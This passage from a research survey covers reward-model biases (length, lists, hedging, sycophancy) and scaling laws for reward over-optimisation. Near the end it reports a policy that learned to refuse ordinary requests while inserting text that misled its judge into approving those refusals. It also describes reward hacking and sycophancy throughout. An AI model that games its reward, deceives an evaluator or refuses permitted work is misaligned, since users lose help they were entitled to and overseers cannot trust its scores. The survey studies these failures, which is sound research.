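| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

Most of the scorers strongly favoured bold type, but their preference for emoji ranged from 15% to 97%. A preference that varies this much between scorers is unlikely to reflect what readers in general want.

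Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased rate, which assumes that formatting has no value to readers. That is doubtful for lists, which people often chose in the exercise above. In a sample of Arena votes, lists appeared in 38.8% of winning answers and 31.7% of losing ones, and bold type in 7.6% and 4.5%. No people judged the 200 matched pairs, so the table can't show how much more the scorers favour formatting than people do.

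The same study measured how little data it takes to create a bias. Zhang and colleagues started from about 71,600 comparisons and removed those containing the format they were testing. A reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected answer was the same except that it had no list. Adding 0.14%, or about 100 pairs, raised the rate to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold type, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

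The size of the effect is less surprising because the answers in each added pair differed only in the list, so the reward model could fit those choices only by scoring lists higher. The researchers had also removed all the data that would have counteracted this. Ordinary preference data contains lists in both preferred and rejected answers, so 100 such pairs would probably matter less there.

### Length, confidence and answer order in newer reward models

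Four of the five reward models in which Fein and colleagues found a penalty on hedging are recent and ranked at or near the top of a public leaderboard. The fifth dates from 2023 and is built on a network called DeBERTa. To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues prepared three answers to each problem in a set of school mathematics problems: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a padded correct one averaging 477. A reward model without length bias should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

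The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer 49.5% of the time when it was short, no better than guessing, and 83.7% of the time when it was padded. It was picking the longer text. All four newer models erred in the opposite direction. The one from the Allen Institute for AI fell from 81.2% on short correct answers to 56.2% on padded ones, and even the least affected fell from 75.2% to 67.7%. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overshoot. Some of the drop may have another cause, because the language model that padded each answer in a single rewrite may also have made it worse in other ways.

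Overconfidence also persisted, and the penalty on hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model could answer the question itself. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, one Skywork model scored the plain right answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time when it could identify the right answer, and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't. Another test added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer. The confidence level that a reward model scored highest was a poor guide to whether it had judged the question correctly, with correlations ranging from zero to 0.35.

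Two of the biases were new to research on reward models. One was that the score of the right answer depended on where it appeared among the four options listed in the question. The DeBERTa model did best when the right answer came last, while the others tended to do best when it came first. The effect varied greatly by subject. For one Skywork model, the gap in accuracy between listing the right answer first and listing it last was 24.3 points in mathematics and 1.8 points on MMLU.

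The other was sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how predictable each of 4,800 answers was to one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. The test compared different answers instead of matched pairs, so a style that tends to accompany better answers would produce the same result.

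### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from these features alone. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but being truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

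Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on answers to 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained the mistake, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. People also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These rates overstate how often an ordinary sycophantic answer would win, because the researchers picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts, using a related reward model to find the most convincing.

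Agreeing with the user is often right, so counting how often people prefer agreement doesn't show whether the agreement was warranted. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore graded whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They compared how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one with how often it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

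Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters prefer agreement only weakly, and mainly where agreement is often appropriate. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second fits Anthropic's data better than Arena's. On Arena, the difference was 14.2 points for valid factual claims but 23.4 points for invalid claims about morals or relationships, where a user most needs to be corrected. On Community Alignment, the corresponding figure for invalid claims was −2.3, so the bias seems to depend on who the raters are and what they are asked to judge.

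Recent reward models remain sycophantic. Fein and colleagues selected questions that a reward model could answer correctly, so its error rate without any suggestion was zero. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user, the reward models scored that wrong answer highest between 24% and 63% of the time.

### Which biases a simple correction removed

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases without retraining. For each bias, they averaged a reward model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a score) separately over answers with and without the feature. They then deleted the part of every activation that lay along the difference between the two averages.

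The correction removed most of the hedging penalty. Before it, hedging a right answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 9 to 31 points. Afterwards, the effect ranged from a 2-point loss to a 4-point gain. The correction also narrowed the length gap, raising the Allen Institute model's accuracy on padded answers from 56.2% to 75.5%. Order bias fell sharply in the DeBERTa model but barely changed in some of the others. Average accuracy on a general benchmark dropped by less than a point.

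The correction did not fix sycophancy. On a mixed set of reasoning tasks, one Skywork model's agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. But the model had become less responsive to the user in general, because on questions it had got wrong, its agreement with correct suggestions also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Fein and colleagues expect a correction based on a single direction to fail for writing style too, because style is hard to separate from content.

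### Biases copied from raters and biases the reward model adds

More careful raters would remove the biases that a reward model learns from people, but not those with other causes. The bias towards lists seems to come from people, who also preferred lists in both the training comparisons and the matched pairs. The penalty on hedging comes partly from people, since human raters also marked hedged answers down.

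The preference for jargon seems to have entered reward models less directly. Raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time in the training comparisons, but only 20.9% of the time when jargon was the only difference. In ordinary answers, technical terms may accompany expertise that raters value, and a reward model can then learn to favour the terms themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same possibility for sycophancy, suggesting that raters who rightly reward agreement with valid claims may teach the reward model to favour agreement in general.

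This explanation works less well for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people tended to choose the shorter answer in the matched pairs, while the reward models tended to favour the longer one. Length had about the same relation to human choices in the training comparisons as in the matched pairs.

A reward model's preferences may also come from the earlier training of the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical comparisons, starting from either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They then used each reward model to score every entry in its vocabulary as a complete answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and models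 built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love". Because the comparisons were identical, the raters can't have caused this difference.

With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between reward models built on the two base models narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed there. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 or more comparisons to reduce it substantially, and reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. One-word answers are very different from ordinary chatbot replies, so the effect on those replies may be smaller.

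Automated searches for bias can miss biases that a reward model learned from human raters. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a system that proposes reasons why a reward model preferred one answer to another, then tests each reason by editing the answers. It keeps a reason as a possible bias only if the reward model disagreed with people about that pair of answers. The system would therefore miss a flaw that the model shares with raters, such as a preference for a confident wrong answer.

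### What an audit can predict about training

An audit finds weaknesses that a policy could exploit. Whether the policy will exploit them depends partly on the size of the score difference, which a skew rate doesn't measure. In the exercise example, the jargon version scored 0.7 higher. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the best policy would multiply the odds of jargon over plain wording by about 1,100. A difference of 0.01 would multiply the odds by only 1.1, but it would count equally towards the skew rate.

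The choice of test answers also limits what an audit can detect. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses 1,000 real Arena pairs in which people rejected an answer that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. Using real answers avoids the side effects of rewriting. But a reward model that always chose the shorter answer would get every pair right, so this test can't reveal the overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found.

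More fundamentally, training produces answers unlike those in the audit. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that when developers correct one bias in a reward model, no measurement on a fixed set of audit answers can show whether the correction removed the bias, shifted the policy towards exploiting a different one, or overshot. This holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every audit answer.

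They also showed such a shift by training a small Llama model against one of the Skywork reward models that Fein and colleagues had audited. When they subtracted points for length, the answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident, and the policy got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Without the length penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, even though the audit had shown that this reward model strongly favours answers without hedges.

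## Experiments with a simulated human judge: how the gap grows with optimisation

To see how a reward model behaves on the answers that training produces, researchers have to optimise against it and measure true quality as they go. Using human judges is expensive because it takes many comparisons to estimate how often people prefer one policy's answers to another's, especially when the difference is small. Plotting how quality changes with optimisation means repeating those comparisons at many points for many reward models.

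*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so that any number of answers could be scored cheaply. The experiments treat the gold model's score as the truth. Others had often noticed that too much optimisation made answers worse, but nobody had measured the effect carefully. The paper introduced the now familiar curve in which the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score rises and then falls.

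### How the experiment worked

The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. A policy wrote pairs of answers, and the answer with the higher gold score always counted as the preferred one. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 comparisons this way, kept 10% for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which uses the same design, explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully, and the difference in size imitates that mismatch.

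The researchers then optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy. They used best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples and, separately, reinforcement learning with PPO and no KL penalty. They shifted and scaled the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0 and one unit was one standard deviation.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it was an answer about a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell to −0.34. Results for a single prompt are erratic, and with 30,000 samples the gold score was back up to 0.55. Averaged over many prompts, the scores follow a smooth curve.

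### The two formulas

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy. These formulas fitted best:

Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constant α mainly sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both values depend on the method and the reward model. This β is a fitted constant, unrelated to the penalty weight β in the earlier sections.

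The researchers found the formulas by trying various shapes, not by deriving them from a theory, so it matters whether the formulas predict new data. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (a KL distance of about 6), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples (about 10). The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

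The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). The score falls back to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL distance at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the score is βd.

Finding the number of samples at the best-of-n peak requires the KL distance as a function of n. Let u be an answer's position in the starting policy's ranking by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The best of n samples has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and this is also the ratio between the two distributions. The KL distance is the average logarithm of the ratio, log n + (n − 1) · E[log u]. Since E[log u] is −1/n for the best of n samples,

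KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 (values chosen for easy arithmetic, not taken from the paper). The peak is then at d = 2, a KL distance of 4, which corresponds to about 147 samples.

| Samples | KL distance | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
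| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The first 10 samples produce most of the gain, and the curve is so flat near its peak that going from 147 samples to 1,000 reduces the gain by only 5%.

The conversion assumes that no two answers tie. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as an upper bound, and the true distance can be smaller when the starting policy often gives the same answer. In the earlier example, the flattering answer had a probability of 2%, so a policy that always gives it is at a distance of log 50, or 3.9, while the formula gives 4.5 for 256 samples. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes an estimate that accounts for the chosen answer's probability under the starting policy. The simple formula is adequate for long answers that hardly ever repeat.

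Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n does for the same benefit. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, again chosen for illustration, its gold score peaks at 0.90 at a KL distance of 20 and returns to zero at 148. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n only searches among the starting policy's own answers, so its KL distance grows roughly with log n, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the last. KL distance is therefore a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimised. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

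The paper also suggests what the constants mean. If some of the proxy's error is random noise, the winner's curse described earlier would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, which would lower α. The bend, β, would come mostly from the proxy's failures on answers unlike its training data. The simple kind of noise the paper analyses can't make the gold score fall, so the fall must have another cause. The experiment doesn't establish that unfamiliar answers are that cause.

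### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, and only β changed, falling as size increased. Small changes in β affect the peak a lot because the formula for the peak has β in an exponent. In the illustration above, cutting β by a tenth moves the peak from a KL distance of 20 to 35 and raises it from 0.90 to 1.07.

More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes through the same comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, whereas one pass through four times as many different comparisons gave a substantially higher score. Unlike proxy size, data size had no regular relationship with α and β. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) also found that the gold score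 began to fall earlier when the proxy had been trained on a smaller dataset.

The size of the policy made little difference to overoptimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is surprising because a larger policy might be expected to find the proxy's flaws sooner. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two sizes are too few to settle the question.

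At a given KL distance, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so the gap between them was wider. The penalty also made the policy stop moving earlier, much as ending the run sooner would have. This fits the theory, since a penalty doesn't correct the proxy's errors. A penalty can still help a developer stop near the gold score's peak, if they know where the peak is. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

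They also used their formula to predict the effect of collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model during training. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same. Adding up the rounds gives

gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining thus adds βd log k. If every round ran to its own peak, four rounds would bring four times the gain of one.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy and smaller proxies. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, as the prediction implies, but some remained after the fourth in every variant of the procedure. In most variants, the improvement tailed off after three rounds. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, so the effects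 of the rounds don't simply add up. Gao and colleagues had expected their formula to stop holding beyond some number of rounds.

### A similar curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model. It uses the earlier result that the best policy for a score r satisfies r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant, where β is the penalty weight. DPO replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry formula with this expression, so the policy itself serves as the reward model. The constant cancels, and training adjusts the policy to make the choices in the data more probable.

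Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven penalty weights each, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. With weak penalties, it often peaked after only a quarter of the first pass through the data.

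Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d (the square root of KL distance), fitted about equally well, so the data confirm the rise and fall but don't show which formula is better. The experiment was also less controlled than the original, because GPT-4 judged the summaries but people had supplied the preferences. Some of the fall could reflect differences between GPT-4's judgements and theirs.

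The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest was more robust and, with IPO, hardly declined at all. Policy size had made little difference in the original experiment, but larger reward models had given later peaks. The two findings are compatible because a larger DPO policy is also a larger reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the preference data constrains the policy. Suppose one rater preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody saw answer C. If the reference policy gave A and B equally often, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equally often. A policy that gives A and B 50% each has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and C 98%, however bad C is. In a small artificial task, all three methods shifted probability to sequences not in the data.

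### How much optimisation the preference data can support

The original formulas give no rule for how far to optimise with a given number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one by treating the permitted KL distance, K, and the number of comparisons, M, as separate budgets.

Their model is very simple. Every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers suitable. Whoever collects the comparisons picks the pairs without knowing the rewards or the prompts to come, and the reference policy also chooses without regard to reward. Under these assumptions, no policy can improve on the reference policy by more than

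σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit has two parts. The first comes from a standard inequality, which caps the gain at K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t. The best choice of t gives σ√(2K). The second part depends on M, the number of comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt, and they carry no information about any other answers. Even someone who knew the best of those 2pM answers could expect a gain of at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)), because the highest of many draws from a bell curve grows very slowly with the number of draws.

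If M is 100,000 and p is 1%, the limit stops rising at a KL distance of 7.6, where the gain is 3.9 standard deviations. Ten times as much data raises the distance to only 9.9 and the gain to only 4.5 standard deviations.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of about σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when both budgets are large. They describe the limits as tight to within a factor of √2, which holds for very large M. In the example, however, the second formula levels off at a KL distance of 1.5 instead of 7.6. Their advice to let K grow in line with log(pM) therefore indicates how the budget should scale, but can't be used to calculate it for a particular reward model.

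The theory matches the rise in the original curves, because a gain proportional to √K is a gain proportional to d, as in the αd term of both formulas. The reinforcement learning formula is too steep for the theory just above zero, but with the illustrative constants this happens only at KL distances below about 0.0001.

The theory doesn't predict the fall in gold score. Its limit levels off, and its proof assumes an ideal proxy that gives each answer its expected gold reward given the comparisons. With such a proxy, the average gold score always equals the average proxy score, so over-optimisation can't occur. The fall in real experiments must come from the ways trained reward models differ from this ideal.

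The experiments test how the peak gold score depends on M. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to prompts from Arena, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from its labels. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score under best-of-n, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

Peak quality therefore grows very slowly with data, but the evidence for the exact formula is weaker. A line in plain log M explained 99.0%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant for the smallest proxy, though it was for the two larger ones when the labels had no noise. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so 600 comparisons covered two prompts and 300,000 covered 1,000. The variety of prompts may therefore matter as much as the number of comparisons.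 They used best-of-n and reweighted sampled answers, and didn't train any policies.

### Reward models that write their verdicts

Many recent reward models are generative language models that write a verdict as text, sometimes after a passage of reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with such judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The gold model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9. Judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict its scores and then served as the reward for training three different policies.

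With judges that gave a score directly, most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores rose and then collapsed, as before. Larger judges generally delayed the collapse and raised the peak gold score, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented the collapse.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied creative writing. Its gold model, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on pairs of Reddit stories to predict which had received more votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. The policy repeatedly wrote two stories, a judge smaller than the gold model picked one, and DPO trained the policy on the choice. Larger judges generally led to stories that the gold model scored higher, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy.

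Accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to how useful a judge would be in training. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often at every size, yet judges that answered directly produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one experiment, a policy trained by a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 and then dropped to 501. The two types of judge had also learned by different methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference. Accuracy was also a poor guide when comparing snapshots of a single reasoning judge: one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* likewise found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance.

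With a reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best at the end. Larger policies may therefore exploit a judge's flaws sooner, which complicates the earlier finding on policy size. The findings may not conflict, though, because Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL distance, not by number of steps.

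### What the gold score leaves out

All these experiments measure the gap between a proxy and a gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and people, which Gao and colleagues call their main limitation. If both models give a high score to the confident but wrong answer "The capital is Almaty", both scores rise as the policy learns to give it. In the riddle experiment, the answer chosen from 30,000 samples was a description of a pothole. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave the correct answer, "A sponge".

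Quality as judged by people could start falling before the gold score does. But the proxies in the original study were tiny by current standards, and a larger one might tolerate more optimisation before quality falls. Developers therefore can't use these curves to choose a safe number of samples or KL distance. The overall shape of the curves is better supported, because it recurs across different tasks and with gold models of several families and sizes.

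Agreement with people isn't enough to make a good gold model. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters 65% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another (66%). But over-optimisation looked qualitatively different when GPT-4 was the only judge than when people gave the feedback. To reproduce the human pattern, the researchers combined 13 simulated raters and flipped 25% of the labels at random. This simulator ranked training methods almost exactly as people did (correlation 0.98). The simulator is therefore better evidence about which method works best than about where a particular run will peak.

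A proxy can also do well because it judges in the same way as the gold model. In Raychev and colleagues' study, the gold model answered directly, and judges that did the same usually trained the higher-rated policies. Reasoning judges did better in Liu and colleagues' study, where the gold model reasoned first. These successful judges had also been trained to imitate the gold model's reasoning. Without that step, reasoning judges with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold model almost as well (85.1 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect), but policies trained on them still collapsed in the usual way.

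Two further checks cast doubt on the gold ratings for creative writing. In one setting, a policy trained by a direct judge began 94% of its stories with the same line at its top-rated snapshot. A different, larger language model also compared the best stories from policies trained by the two types of judge. It chose the stories from direct-judge policies in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to what chance would give.

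Liu and colleagues found a more serious failure that the gold score didn't reveal. Under their reasoning judges, the score rose slowly and then, after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps, sharply, so the curve didn't show the usual sign of over-optimisation, a falling gold score. When the researchers read 100 answers from one of these policies, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. The same policy beat a Google model about 90% of the time on a public creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

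## Training runs judged by people or by task results

A gold model's scores can't show whether people would accept the answers. Other studies have trained a policy against a proxy reward and then had people judge its answers, or checked them against known solutions. Each measurement takes hours of reading, so these studies have fewer points on the curve than the simulated ones, but they show what over-optimised text looks like and whether readers notice anything wrong with it.

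### Summaries that people came to dislike

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those written by the posts' own authors 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate the authors' summaries.

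To find out how far optimisation could go, the researchers trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, each with a different weight on the KL penalty. Contractors compared each policy's summaries with those written by each text's author. The researchers also used the reward model's scores to predict how often people would prefer each policy's summaries, and plotted these predictions against the actual preferences. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation, predicted preference kept rising while actual preference peaked and then fell. At the strongest optimisation, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

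OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that summary quality peaked at a predicted reward roughly equal to the 99th percentile for human-written summaries. Above that score, the reward model was rating the policy's output higher than almost everything people had written, so human-written examples could do little to correct it.

The paper's appendix includes summaries from a policy at a KL distance of about 250. Best-of-n would need around 10¹⁰⁹ samples to move that far. In one post, a 28-year-old man asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. The policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It then mentions harm to his academic progress and ends with a crude insult and "pls". The post doesn't mention logistics or studying. The policy summarized a complaint about a broken fridge as "landlord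 stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???"

All eight printed samples follow nearly the same template. Each contains the phrase "negatively effecting", three question marks in a row, an insult and a plea for help, and six contain the word "stubbornly". Stiennon and colleagues say the summaries still reflect the rough gist of the posts, but some barely do. The writer of one post had complained about a replacement at work who watched Netflix all day, and the summary describes an employee who keeps putting off a replacement.

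Another test suggests that the pleas for help came from the reward model. The researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and aren't asking for advice. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the pointless question about 66% of the time, and a 6.7-billion-parameter one about 25% of the time. Around two thirds of the posts in the dataset were about relationships, where a request for advice often belongs in the summary, so the smaller model may have learned to reward such requests everywhere. The over-optimised policy was also trained against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, though possibly a different version from the one tested here.

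A reward model trained only on human comparisons can therefore drive a policy to write barely readable text, although this took extreme optimisation. At the optimisation strength used for the main results, the larger reward model was still about as reliable as a person. It agreed with contractors on 70% of pairs written by the untrained 6.7-billion-parameter model and 62% of pairs written by the trained one. Agreement between contractors also fell, from 71% to 60%, so the trained model's summaries were probably just harder to tell apart.

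Rewards that aren't learned can fail the same way. The researchers also used best-of-n to optimise ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Human preference peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with any learned reward model.

### How much of the gain was length

The contractors tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write up to the maximum length. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted people's choices from which policy wrote each summary and how the two lengths compared. They used it to estimate what people would prefer if the lengths were equal. Preference for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy over the human-written summaries fell from 70% to 65%, so length accounted for less than half of its advantage.

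The summaries were limited to 48 tokens (words or word fragments), which left little room for padding. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found a much larger effect in chatbot-style answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences. In WebGPT, people had compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model had written both answers and had been instructed to make one of them worse.

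They grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared each group's average score before and after training. Suppose that 100-token answers always score 0 and 200-token answers always score 1. A policy that switches from 100-token answers to 200-token answers gains a full point overall but nothing within either group, so length accounts for the whole gain. The third column below shows how much of the actual gain remained within groups.

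| Preferences | Average length before and after training | Share of reward gain at equal length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which left more overlap in length, the share was 15%. Stack's share may be high partly because its answers were already close to the length limit before training, so the policy could gain little by extending them.

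The last two columns compare ordinary training with training on length alone. The length-only reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, an answer of 100 tokens scores 0.64, one of 156 scores 1 and one of 230 scores 0.53. The win rates show how often simulated raters preferred the trained policy to the untrained one. The length-only reward, which ignores content, did about as well as the reward learned from preferences.

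These raters were language models, which may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain why the policy trained on length won so often. On WebGPT, its answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight answers from the untrained policy averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the win rate fell from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD.

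Longer training gives a different result. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) rewarded a policy with one point per 100 words and scored its answers with a 34-billion-parameter gold model. The gold score rose for the first 1,000 steps and then fell steadily, while the answers kept getting longer. Kim and Seo point out that Singhal and colleagues trained for at most 400 steps. The reward used by Singhal and colleagues also penalised answers beyond the target length, whereas Kim and Seo's had no upper limit. The gold score rose reliably only after Kim and Seo also rewarded relevance and stopped rewarding length on questions with a definite answer.

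The human choices used to train these reward models favoured length only slightly, with people preferring the longer answer in 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons. Yet when the WebGPT reward model scored eight answers to the same question, its scores correlated with length at 0.72 on average. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the model learned. On most training pairs, its scores never clearly separated the two answers. When they did, the longer answer usually scored higher, and most of the model's confident mistakes were on pairs where people had preferred the shorter one. The slight skew in human data seems typical. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate that always choosing the longer answer would match 57.1% of human choices on Chatbot Arena.

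### Length in newer models

Newer models still learn to pad their answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B against a reward model using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a successor to PPO that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark with an automated judge, average length doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a reward rescaled to account for length, the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while average length hardly changed, at 1,178 tokens. The gains matched or exceeded those of ordinary training, so this policy didn't need the extra length to improve. In the WebGPT runs of 2023, by contrast, almost none of the reward gain remained at equal length. However, an automated judge can't establish that people would see the same improvement in the newer model.

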